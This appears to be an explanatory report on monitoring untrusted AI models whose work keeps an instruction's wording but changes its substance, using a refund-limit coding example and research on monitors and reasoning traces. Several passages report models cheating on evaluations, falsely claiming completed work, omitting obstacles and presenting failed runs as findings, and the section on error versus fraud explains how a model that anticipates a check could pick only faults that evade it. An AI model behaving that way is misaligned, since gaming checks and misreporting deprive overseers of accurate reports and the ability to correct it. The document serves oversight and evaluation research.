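# Monitoring untrusted AI models that may keep the wording of a task and change its substance

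## Work that reads as agreed but does something else

Monitoring an untrusted AI model means checking a capable model's work on the assumption that the model might be concealing something. The need is greatest with AI agents, which are models that use tools and run code to carry out long, multi-step tasks with little human involvement. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), writing for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, say that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents behave as intended. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for acting directly, by editing files, running code or moving money, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools that agents use.

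Work can match the vocabulary and figures of its instructions and still do something else. This is harder to notice than a program that crashes or a report that contradicts itself, because a reader who compares the work with the instructions finds the expected wording and may well approve it.

### A refund rule

Suppose a shop asks a model to write the code that pays refunds. The shop's rule is that refunds above 500 pounds per order need a second approval. The model delivers this:

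```
for item in order.items:
    if item.refund > 500:
        require_second_approval(order)
```

The limit is there, and so are the comparison and the call for approval. But the code applies the limit to each item, so an order of two 300-pound items goes through with no second approval, although the shop is paying out 600 pounds. Code that follows the rule adds up the order first:

```
if sum(item.refund for item in order.items) > 500:
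    require_second_approval(order)
```

| Refund requested | Total | Under the rule | Under the delivered code |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item at £400 | £400 | No second approval | No second approval |
| One item at £600 | £600 | Second approval | Second approval |
| Two items at £300 | £600 | Second approval | No second approval |
| Ten items at £500 | £5,000 | Second approval | No second approval |

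The two versions disagree only when an order totals more than 500 pounds but no single item exceeds 500 pounds, so they agree on every one-item order. Any order containing an item over 500 pounds is itself over 500 pounds, so the delivered code never triggers an approval request that the rule does not require, and staff have no needless requests to complain about. As the last row of the table shows, there is no limit on the size of an order that can go through without the required approval.

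Suppose the shop also wants a written procedure for staff who handle refunds by telephone, and the model writes: "Check the value of each item to be refunded. If it is above £500, obtain a second approval before releasing payment." This repeats the slip, because "it" refers to the value of each item. The procedure can't be run like code, but an overseer can read it or work through an imaginary order by hand. Experienced staff may keep applying the rule they remember, which would hide the fault until a new colleague follows the procedure as written.

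### The terms

The model that wrote the refund code is an *untrusted model*, a capable model whose work people check on the assumption that it might be hiding something. The label describes how overseers treat the model and does not require evidence of misconduct. A *trusted model* is one that its overseers are confident is not working against them. Trusted models are usually weaker, so overseers do not simply give them the job.

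That confidence needs its own justification. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally, and that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. The paper proposes that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test its safety claims, and it therefore includes the trustworthiness of the monitors among the claims to test.

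The *governing specification* is the set of instructions, rules or requirements that a piece of work must satisfy. In the example it is one sentence, and the words "per order" make it clear that the delivered code breaks the rule. If the shop had written only that refunds above 500 pounds need a second approval, the code would have been a fair reading of a vague rule. Chetan Arora, a software and cybersecurity specialist at Monash University, says in The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash* that a monitoring system can be no better than the boundary it checks against, and that many organisations have never written that boundary down. Written requirements can be poor too. *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements* (2026), an industrial report on using AI to compare cybersecurity code with its requirements, describes many requirements that contradicted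 one another or that nobody could verify.

A *change of substance* is a change in what the work does or commits people to, rather than in how it is worded. The amount of altered text is a poor measure of it. "A second person must sign off any order whose refunds come to more than 500 pounds" shares few words with the shop's rule but means the same thing. Yet replacing the single word "order" with "item" in the original rule changes what the shop pays out.

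A *monitor* is a person, program or model that examines the work and gives it a verdict or a suspicion score. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, notes in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI models as monitors. Developers can also use several monitors in sequence. The system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) starts with probes on a model's internal activity, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent and finally human responders. How well monitoring works depends partly on the model being monitored. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses *monitorability* to mean the degree to which people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Taylor and colleagues believe that monitorability is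 weakening.

A monitor's *detection rate* is the share of altered work that it flags, where "altered" covers any change of substance, whatever the cause. Its *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound work that it flags. Judging a monitor requires both rates, since one that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes the matching errors in AI code review as false acceptance of a buggy program and false rejection of a correct one. The paper also points out that many real reviews have no comprehensive tests or formal specification, so the reviewer must judge from the code and a requirement written in ordinary language.

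False alarms matter more than their rate suggests, because most work is sound. If a monitor with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% checks ten altered pieces of work and a thousand sound ones, it flags nine of the altered pieces and fifty of the sound ones. Somebody has to look at all 59, and about six in every seven are false alarms. Srikumar and Nguyen describe the result in computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false.

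### Three causes of a departure

The faulty refund code could have come about in at least three ways, and the file would look the same in each.

The model may simply have made a mistake. In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave 148 difficult Python tasks to two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and collected about 200 bugs from each. Two experienced programmers reviewed each bug and judged that a person who didn't know Python could recognise 169 of Claude's 203 bugs, and 156 of DeepSeek's 191, from a plain-language description of what the code did. Between 43.6% and 46.7% of those recognisable bugs arose because the model filled a gap in the prompt with a plausible guess. For example, it might drop records that the user expected to keep, or return a fallback value where the user wanted an error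 message. The rest included missing steps, wrong operations and wrong values. The refund mistake belongs with these, because the shop did say "per order".

In many of these cases, the code mostly followed the prompt but carried out a slightly different intent, as in the refund example, though without bad faith. The study probably undercounts the subtlest cases because its bugs came from tasks with about five tests each, and a departure that passed all of them was unlikely to be collected. Such faults also occur in mature code, and the industrial report on requirements describes a high-priority bug in a WiFi code base. According to the report, conventional tests can struggle with this class of defect because the fault depends on what the requirement means.

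A second possibility is that the model was working towards a score. Say the shop supplied a few test orders of one item each and told the model to make the tests pass. The per-item code passes them all, so thinking further about the words "per order" would not raise the model's score. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers more flagrant versions of this. It defines cheating as taking an action that is outside the task's scope, or that the rules forbid, to reach the goal by a route the task should not permit. Every model that AISI tested for this attempted it, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

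When AISI calls something corner-cutting, it doesn't necessarily mean that the model intended to deceive. When its staff asked models about what they had done, the models often described a forbidden action as an allowed one, and AISI accepts that some of this may be genuine misunderstanding. Corner-cutting can therefore range from something close to honest error to something worse, since AISI also warns that more capable models could try harder to conceal such actions.

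The remaining possibility is deliberate concealment, in which the model represents the rule correctly but aims at a weaker limit and writes code that a reviewer is likely to pass. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy research institute CSIS, recounts documented cases of advanced models lying, hiding capabilities and sabotaging tasks. Many of the most worrying cases come from controlled experiments in which researchers introduced competing instructions, threats of shutdown or opportunities to evade oversight. These experiments show that models can behave this way under staged conditions, but they give almost no idea how often it would happen in a shop's refund code.

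An overseer can reject the code without knowing which of these happened. Financial auditors similarly look for misstatements due to fraud but leave others to decide whether anyone legally committed fraud. The cause matters earlier, when the overseer decides which checks to rely on.

### Why success against errors may not carry over

Return to the shop, and suppose that it tests refund code with three orders of one item each, at 400, 500 and 600 pounds. Suppose too that honest mistakes in such code come in four kinds, with these invented frequencies:

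| Kind of mistake | Share of honest mistakes | Do the three test orders expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong limit, such as £5,000 | 40% | Yes |
| "£500 or more" in place of "above £500" | 30% | Yes |
| Approval step missing | 20% | Yes |
| Limit applied to each item | 10% | No |

The detection rate is 40 + 30 + 20 = 90%. In general, if a share *p* of departures is of a given kind and the check catches a fraction *d* of that kind, the overall detection rate is the sum of *p* × *d* over all the kinds:

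D = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ

The check determines the *d*s, and whatever produces the departures determines the *p*s. For honest error, the *p*s depend on how models happen to go wrong. A model that means to get past the check, and can guess what it consists of, sets the *p*s itself. It can make only departures of the fourth kind, and the detection rate then falls from 90% to zero although the shop has changed nothing. Corner-cutting can have much the same result without any plan to evade the check, because a model that revises its code until the visible tests pass leaves only the faults that those tests miss.

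Auditing rules have long included this distinction. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) separates fraud from error by whether the underlying action was intentional. Its *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), which covers audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, states that auditors are more likely to miss a misstatement caused by fraud than one caused by error, and that procedures effective for finding error "may not be effective in detecting fraud". The risk is higher still when managers commit the fraud, because they can often manipulate the records or override the controls. A model that writes both the refund code and its tests is in a rather similar position.

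In computer security, a reliable program has to withstand random faults, which Schneier calls "Murphy's computer" in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, while a secure program has to withstand an intelligent adversary who wants it to fail at the worst possible time. Anderson and Needham named the second case in *Programming Satan's Computer*, a paper on the short exchanges of messages that computers use to identify one another over a network. These exchanges may be only two to five messages long, and experts had published and studied them, but one flaw went unnoticed for twelve years and another for seventeen. A designer can always check for what the paper calls "the old familiar sins", but people occasionally invent new ones.

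Both comparisons may overstate the danger from a model. An attacker on a network can usually fail and try again, whereas overseers can withdraw a model after catching it once. The model also has to guess correctly what the check will be. And some checks work regardless of motive: an order of two 300-pound items exposes the refund fault whether the model introduced it by mistake or on purpose. Concealment affects how likely the shop's tests are to include such an order. This is a good reason to keep the model from choosing the test cases and to make them hard to predict. The IAASB requires auditors to include some unpredictability in the nature, timing and extent of their procedures.

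### The checks

*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides oversight of a model into audits before deployment, monitoring during operation, and investigation of incidents afterwards. The checks below apply to individual pieces of work and are listed in the order an overseer would normally use them.

- Reading the output: a person or a model compares the finished work with its specification.
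- Reading the reasoning with the actions: the monitor also receives the text that the model wrote while working, and a record of the steps it took.
- Running the work: overseers try the code on chosen cases, compare it with another version, or prove that it has some property.
- Sampling again: the model does a suspicious step afresh, and overseers compare the answers.
- Rewriting: a trusted model corrects or replaces the work before anyone uses it.
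- Using several monitors: overseers combine verdicts, and gain less the more the monitors' errors overlap.
- Auditing: people examine a limited number of items at length.

Running the work has no direct equivalent for the staff procedure, which therefore depends more heavily on the other checks.

Researchers also test oversight by having people or models try to defeat it. The findings appear only in outline, with no account of how anyone got past a check.

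## Checking the output against the specification by reading it

Reading is usually the check that takes the least effort. It needs only the specification and the finished work, and it works for the shop's staff procedure as well as its code. But a casual reading can easily go wrong. Someone who looks in the refund code for a second approval above 500 pounds will find the number and the approval call, and may stop there.

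### Splitting the specification

A more careful reader splits the governing specification into statements that can each be true or false on their own. For each statement, the reader finds the corresponding passage or line of code and judges that pair separately. The reader also records any statement that has no corresponding part in the work, and anything in the work that no statement requires.

The shop's rule was that refunds above 500 pounds per order need a second approval. That short sentence yields at least five statements:

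| Statement | Delivered code | Staff procedure |
|---|---|---|
| The amount that counts is the total refunded on the order | Contradiction: `item.refund` | Contradiction: "the value of each item" |
| The limit is £500, and exactly £500 is within it | Agreement: `> 500` | Agreement: "above £500" |
| A refund over the limit needs another approval | Agreement, if `require_second_approval` does what its name suggests | Agreement |
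| The approval comes before the money goes out | No answer in these lines | Agreement: "before releasing payment" |
| The second approver is a different person from the first | No answer in these lines | No answer |

The fault now has its own row, and the gaps are useful too. For the code, they show that the reader should check the approval function, which may or may not hold back the payment. For the procedure, the last row shows that one employee could approve the same refund twice, which the shop may never have considered.

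The check can miss an error if the list leaves out part of the specification. Someone who shortens the rule to "refunds above 500 pounds need a second approval" has lost the words "per order" and will pass the faulty code. Overseers should write the list before they open the output, so that the output's wording can't influence them, and they shouldn't leave the job to the untrusted model. A trusted model could draft the list, with a person checking that every word of the specification appears in some statement.

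The reader needs a second pass, from the work back to the specification, to find additions. Suppose the delivered code also exempted purchases by the shop's own staff. A reader following the table would not find that line, because the rows cover only what the shop asked for. The reader has to go through the work and ask what each part is for. This is tedious, since most of the extra material in ordinary code is harmless logging and error handling.

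An average of the verdicts can hide a failure that makes the output unacceptable. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models regular tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, and graded the results against the items they would expect an employee's work to satisfy. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, satisfied 65% of the items on average, but they may have scored mostly on the easier ones. Epoch would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. Similarly, the refund code could satisfy four of its five statements and fail the fifth, which sets how much money can leave the shop without a second approval.

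Long lists also produce more false alarms. Suppose a reader wrongly faults a share *e* of the statements that a piece of work satisfies, and that these slips are independent. The chance that a sound piece of work gets at least one false alarm against *n* statements is then

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If a reader checks 40 statements and has a 2% chance of wrongly faulting each one, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 55%, assuming the errors are independent. Rechecking each faulted statement removes many of these false alarms and takes much less effort than rereading the whole work.

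### What counts as the same substance

Two versions of a text have the same substance when each entails the other. One statement entails another if there is no situation in which the first is true and the second is false.

The shop's rule entails the staff procedure, since any order containing an item above 500 pounds is itself above 500 pounds. The procedure is weaker than the rule, because staff can follow it exactly and still break the rule by paying for an order of two 300-pound items without a second approval.

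It is better to ask whether someone could follow the procedure and still break the rule than to ask whether everything in the procedure agrees with the rule. The second question tests only whether the rule entails the procedure, which it does here, so the reader will find nothing wrong. That test is still needed to find additions. For example, a procedure that required a second approval for every refund would satisfy the rule but slow the staff down for no reason the shop gave. Work complies with its specification if it entails the specification, but it has the same substance only if the specification also entails the work.

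For programs, sameness means the same behaviour on every permitted input. If *f* and *g* are two programs and *X* is the set of permitted inputs, they have the same substance when

f(x) = g(x) for every x in X

By this definition, one order of two 300-pound items proves that the delivered refund code differs from the correct version. Testing a million one-item orders would not reveal the difference, because the two versions agree on one-item orders.

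Whether the two versions are equivalent can depend on which inputs are permitted. If the shop's system allowed only one item per order, they would be equivalent and the overseer could accept the delivered code. If the system recorded deductions as negative items, the versions would differ in a new way. An order with a 600-pound item and a 150-pound deduction would total 450 pounds, so the rule would not require a second approval but the delivered code would. The overseer also has to decide what counts as behaviour, because two programs that make identical approval decisions still differ if one also emails the customer's details to a supplier.

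No general method can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, a classic result in computability theory. Readers have to reason about each pair, and similar wording is weak evidence of equivalence, since the faulty and correct refund code share most of their text. *EquiBench* (2025) tests whether AI models can tell equivalent programs from non-equivalent ones, using 2,400 pairs. Equivalence has to hold for all possible inputs, so a model can't establish it from a few examples.

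### When the specification consists of values

The shop's rule has a number in it, but many specifications are looser, and OpenAI recently made a prominent one looser still. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's reason, given in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The company also retired much of its detailed style guidance.

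OpenAI had intended an earlier version of its Model Spec, announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, to list every reason a model should refuse a request. With a complete list, a reader can check whether the reason for a refusal is on it and object if it isn't.

Values are harder to check this way. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following relevant social and professional norms, and doing work that people can rely on. A reader can easily split this into statements, but can't check any of them against a particular line of the refund code. The reader has to judge the whole work, and needs to know who the customers are and what the norms of the trade are. Two honest readers may disagree, and then even the detection rate and the false-alarm rate become uncertain, because both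 depend on agreement about which work is altered.

Values can also conflict with one another. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, makes this point about OpenAI's five values, and complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. Conflicts are a problem for an overseer because bad work can be defended as a compromise between the values. If the shop had told its model only to handle large refunds carefully and not keep customers waiting, the per-item limit would pass as a reasonable compromise, and the reader would have no wording such as "per order" to cite against it.

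Still, values can cover cases that rules miss. A clerk who splits a 900-pound refund across two orders of 450 pounds follows the shop's rule but defeats its purpose, and a reader who checks only the rule will approve both payments. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in the cases its users didn't anticipate. The same passage warns against a model that privately decides what somebody "really" wants, because it replaces the person's judgement with its own. A reader who sees only the result will find it hard to tell either failure from good interpretation. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges current models don't fully reflect the new Spec, so overseers can't yet assume that the training has worked.

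The new Spec does keep some firm rules. Mowshowitz finds that its red lines and the basic order of priority among instructions are unchanged. Under one of its highest-priority instructions, a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even when the task looks like a test. A reader with a record of the model's actions can check that much as they would check a 500-pound limit. An overseer who has only values to go on can also create rules for a particular job by deciding some cases beforehand. For example, the shop might decide that two orders from one customer on the same day count as one, and a reader can then check the work against that decision.

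### How well models judge substance

People can't read everything that models produce, so another model often does the reading. A Carnegie Mellon University study dealt with a problem fairly similar to the shop's. According to Inc. Russia, a business publication, ten specialists from US national laboratories set 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Nine AI systems attempted all of them, and the researchers had GPT-6 Astra judge the 135 resulting papers, checking each one four times.

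About 114 papers failed the check for scientific integrity, mostly because the systems described work they hadn't done. Some systems gave figures that contradicted their own logs, and in 21 cases a system narrowed the task without saying so, which is a change of substance in the sense used here. When scientists compared their own views with the judge model's, they agreed with it every time about the direction of the research but only about two-thirds of the time about its scientific quality.

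GPT-6 Astra was also one of the nine contestants. Of the 21 papers it passed on integrity, 11 were its own. These figures can't rule out that it favoured its own work, though it may simply have written better papers. An overseer who has a model check its sibling's work runs a similar risk, because the model may approve the work for reasons that have little to do with the specification. A judge from another developer should help, to the extent that its errors don't overlap with the author model's.

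Models do particularly badly where the only standard is expert opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. For each research question, four researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The team kept only judgements that researchers made with strong confidence, and only pairs at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference on 60% of them, while the team estimated that other researchers would agree on 77%.

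The frontier models that Baig and colleagues tested scored from about 41% to 60%, and even 60% is not clearly better than guessing. The standard deviation for someone who guesses at 92 pairs is √(0.25 / 92), or about 5.2 percentage points, so about 95% of guessers would score between 40% and 60%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

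The human figure somewhat overstates how well people do. Before discussion, researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% for the strongly confident judgements they made after discussion, and the two-point gap between proposals accounts for much of the remaining rise. In a reply on the forum LessWrong, the *TASTE* post's author accepted that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another commenter estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal.

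A single overseer who reads quickly should therefore not expect to do much better than a model on questions of this kind. The discussions suggest that talking with a second reader could help and would take little effort. Some disagreements arose because one researcher had misread a proposal the first time, and a conversation can expose that sort of mistake.

TASTE concerns the quality of proposals rather than their compliance with instructions, so it is only indirectly relevant to the shop's code. When both proposals answered the same research question, Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models gave too much weight to how well each proposal addressed that question. On 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%. A judge that gives too much credit for fitting the prompt is poorly suited to catching work that keeps the prompt's wording but changes its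 substance. The team also averaged the models' answers to reduce the effect of the order in which the two proposals appeared, which is unrelated to their substance.

Models may improve faster on questions that can be settled by measurement. The *TASTE* post predicts that developers will build tests of research judgement around measurable results and use them to improve their models, but says it is unclear how far the gains will carry over to questions that are hard to verify. The refund code's behaviour is easier to measure, since a given order either triggers a second approval or doesn't.

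The prompt can greatly affect how strictly a model judges. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones. With a standard prompt, LLaMA-3.3-70B, an older open model from Meta, caught only 5.4% of the proposals that experts considered unsound, though it rejected none of the sound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals but also rejected 25.6% of the sound ones.

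Suppose the same rates applied to ten altered pieces of work and a thousand sound ones. With the standard prompt, the model would probably miss at least nine of the ten altered pieces. With the aggressive prompt, it would catch five or six but also flag 256 sound pieces. Current models may judge much better than this one, but an overseer still needs to measure both rates with the prompt that the monitor will use.

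### What readers find and what they miss

Readers are good at spotting omissions. Suppose the shop had also asked for a record of who gave each approval, and the code kept none. A test that checked only the approvals would still pass, but a reader going through a list of the requirements would find that no code matched this one. Plain contradictions, such as a limit of 5,000 pounds instead of 500, are also easy to notice if someone compares the two numbers.

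Stated intent also makes a reader's work easier. If the delivered code carried the comment "apply the limit to each item", the reader could compare that comment with the shop's rule without knowing any Python. Yuan and colleagues' results on plain-language descriptions of code also suggest that such descriptions help. But a description helps only if it is accurate. If the comment read "apply the limit to the order total" above the same faulty loop, a reader who trusted it would be worse off than one who ignored it. So the reader has to compare the comment with the code as well as with the rule.

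A reader also can't easily notice that something is missing if no one requested it. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety documentation, which reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A report that leaves out a failed step can look complete. The overseer can require the model to list every step that failed or that it skipped, so that a reader would notice if the list were missing. The reader would still not catch a list that falsely reads "none".

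Reading is much weaker when an effect depends on several places at once. Suppose that returned goods arrive at the shop's warehouse in parcels, and the refund system has these two files:

```
# approvals.py
def check(order):
    if sum(item.refund for item in order.items) > 500:
        require_second_approval(order)

# returns.py
for item in parcel.items:
    check(Order(items=[item]))
    pay(item)
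```

The first file follows the rule exactly. The second loops through the returned items, checking and paying for each one, but it puts every item into a separate new order. The total in the first file is therefore always the price of one item, which brings back the per-item limit. A reader who checks one file at a time could approve both, since the loop looks ordinary. Reading every combination soon becomes impractical, because a program with 40 functions has 780 pairs to check, not counting larger groups.

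The same thing happens outside refund systems. In one of Epoch's tasks, Hong and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra run a pilot experiment on other models. Astra set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the write-up would see a clear result that answered the question. To find the fault, a reader has to connect the result with a setting in the experiment's configuration.

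Even a few lines of code can mishandle rare inputs. The corrected refund code adds up the items in each request it receives. If a customer returns one 300-pound item on Monday and another from the same order on Thursday, the system may send the code two separate requests. Neither will trigger a second approval, though the words "per order" suggest that the shop would want one. A reader who thinks of this case can settle it in a minute by asking how the system stores earlier refunds. Most readers won't think of it, but a test program that generates thousands of refund histories has a fair chance of producing it.

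## Reading the model's reasoning together with its actions

Many models write out their reasoning before they act or answer. This text, called the *reasoning trace* or chain of thought, gives an overseer evidence beyond the finished work and the record of the model's actions.

### What a trace adds

Suppose the shop has a full record of how the model produced the refund code. The model opened the rule, opened three test orders of one item each, wrote the loop, ran the tests and reported that all three passed. That record would look the same whether the model made a mistake, worked towards the tests or meant to weaken the limit. A trace could separate the three:

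| Sentence in the trace | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| "The limit is £500, so I'll check each refund against it." | Honest mistake |
| "The rule is per order, but every test order has one item, so a per-item check will pass." | Working towards a score |
| "The rule is per order. A per-item check looks similar and lets more money through." | Concealment |

The shop's next step depends on the cause. After a mistake it might reword its instructions, and after the second sentence it would write better tests. After the third it would have to re-examine everything else the model had written.

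OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for that model, makes a similar distinction. A monitor that sees only actions can flag highly destructive ones, because they are usually obvious. Subtler misbehaviour is harder to detect, because deliberately poor work can look just like an honest failure.

The extra reading costs money, since a trace can run to tens of thousands of words. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool-using work for outside customers, including the traces, and describes the computing cost as significant. The shop may not be able to read the traces itself. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared models from several developers but had to leave out Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 series and Anthropic's Claude 4 series, because those developers gave customers only summaries of the models' reasoning. Developers withhold the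 raw text because rivals could train their own models on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. A customer who gets only a summary has to rely on the developer's own monitoring.

### Five conditions

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out five conditions that must all hold for a trace to be useful for monitoring. It arranges them as a chain, so if several fail, the earliest failure shows where monitoring first broke down.

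First, the trace has to exist, and the model has to need it. A language model produces each fragment of text in one pass through its network, and only so much reasoning fits into a pass. For longer reasoning, today's leading models write intermediate steps and read them back. Researchers have built experimental models that carry those steps forward as internal numbers instead, although no developer has confirmed using such a design in a leading model. Davies and Bearman therefore want developers to show qualified outsiders the raw traces and the relevant details of a model's architecture. Whether a model needs a trace also depends on the task. A capable model could write the three-line faulty refund loop without any written reasoning, so the shop would learn almost nothing from an empty trace.

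The trace must also be in language people can read. Some models drift into shorthand and odd word choices. When OpenAI published extracts from the reasoning of misbehaving agents, it printed plain-language interpretations beside them. The proposed measure is a score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), given by a model whose ratings researchers have calibrated against human ratings. Readers can at least tell when they can't follow a trace.

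An unfaithful trace is more dangerous, because it may read perfectly well. The third condition is that the text reflects the computation that produced the answer. A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. It may need to write something in order to reach the answer, although the words don't describe what the network is computing. Or it may carry information in word choices that look ordinary to a reader. Each possibility needs its own test:

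- To look for justifications written afterwards, researchers add a hint to a question and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the trace should mention the hint.
- To find out whether the written steps matter, they alter or remove some and see whether the answer gets worse.
- To look for hidden information, they reword the trace while keeping its meaning. If performance falls, the exact wording was doing work that no reader could see.

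Some models have done poorly on the hint test. In an Anthropic experiment from April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a report in the Brazilian magazine Exame. Both models are now old. The test may also be too strict. Zaman and Srivastava, whose work Exame describes, found that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

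Guan and colleagues doubt that overseers need faithfulness at all. In their view, a monitor only needs to identify a particular property of the model's behaviour, and a trace can reveal that property even if it leaves out much of the computation. The shop, for example, only needs to learn that the limit applies to each item. This seems right for a single known question. It helps less when an overseer doesn't know what to ask, because an incomplete trace may leave out something nobody thought to check.

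The fourth condition is that the monitor catches harmful behaviour, which depends on the monitor as well as the trace. Guan and colleagues give the example of a faithful trace in French and a monitor that cannot read French. A monitor may also accept a biased argument that the model wrote without intending to mislead. The monitor also has to be switched on. OpenAI has said that its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the agents that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 if the monitor had been running.

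Finally, the trace has to add something that the actions don't already show. Davies and Bearman would measure this by running the same monitor with actions only, with reasoning only and with both. If the gap between the scores shrinks, traces may have become less informative or action monitoring may have improved, so developers need to publish the separate scores as well as the difference. Davies and Bearman propose five measures. In an audit of public documents up to mid-October 2026, they found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published some but not all of them.

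### Measuring how much a monitor can tell

Researchers need to know the right answer to score a monitor, and the right answer is hard to know when the question is why a model did something. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI built a suite of 13 evaluations in 24 environments that avoids this problem in three ways.

In an *intervention* evaluation, researchers change one thing in the task and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The shop could give its model the refund rule with and without a manager's remark that customers hate waiting. If per-item limits were more common with the remark, a good monitor should find signs of the remark's influence in some of those runs.

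It is hard to say how many, because the model might have written a per-item limit anyway. Guan and colleagues work with the smallest number consistent with the results. In their example, a model picks a certain answer 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with one. The hint accounts for a rise of 60 percentage points, so it must be responsible for at least

0.60 / 0.85 ≈ 71%

of those answers. A monitor that flags 71% of them gets full marks for detection. This can be generous. The model in the example follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so the hint is really responsible for 0.80 / 0.85, or about 94%, and a monitor could miss a quarter of those cases without losing a mark. The gap closes as the behaviour becomes rarer without the hint, so the team recommends open-ended questions, which a model seldom answers in the hinted way by chance.

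A *process* evaluation uses problems with only a few known routes to the answer. Experts list the theorems that any correct solution to a mathematics or physics problem must use, and other experts check the list. When the model answers correctly, the monitor has to find one of those routes in the model's work. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model took another route, since it may have made an arithmetic error, so these evaluations measure only the detection rate.

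In an *outcome-property* evaluation, researchers ask the monitor about something they can establish from the result. For example, the team gave models coding tasks that nobody could complete honestly. If the tests pass, the model must have tampered with them or cheated in some other way, and the monitor has to flag the cheating.

The team reports most results as a score called *g-mean²*, which is the detection rate multiplied by the share of sound work that the monitor passes:

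g-mean² = detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)

A monitor with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% scores 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it passes no sound work. One that decides by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one with a detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1% scores about 0.98.

Multiplying the rates lets researchers compare models that misbehave at different frequencies. The F1 score, a common alternative, is twice the number of correct flags divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false alarms and the misses. In the earlier example of ten altered pieces of work and a thousand sound ones, the 90% monitor's F1 is 18 / 69, or 0.26. With a thousand altered pieces, the same monitor's F1 rises to 1,800 / 1,950, or 0.92, while its g-mean² stays at 0.855.

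The shop should not choose a monitor by this score alone. A monitor with a 95% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate also scores 0.855, but it would raise 100 false alarms per thousand sound pieces of work instead of 50. For an intervention evaluation, the formula uses the adjusted detection rate and combines the false-alarm results measured with and without the change, so a monitor can't score well by performing well in only one condition.

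### Reasoning against actions

In Guan and colleagues' tests, monitors given only actions and final answers did moderately well. Monitors given only the reasoning did much better, and those given everything generally did best. Longer traces were usually easier to monitor.

The main exception involved lies that need little thought. In one group of tasks, the model's tools all failed or essential information was missing, and the model could either admit this or claim to have finished. Some models falsely claimed to have finished, and their traces showed no sign of the lie. This fits the first of the five conditions, since a model can write "all tests passed" without working anything out. In the other outcome-property tests, the only misses the team found seemed to come from wrong labels.

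These results also give developers a way to improve monitoring. They can often replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, and get similar ability with more informative traces. The smaller model uses more computing power overall, and the team calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax".

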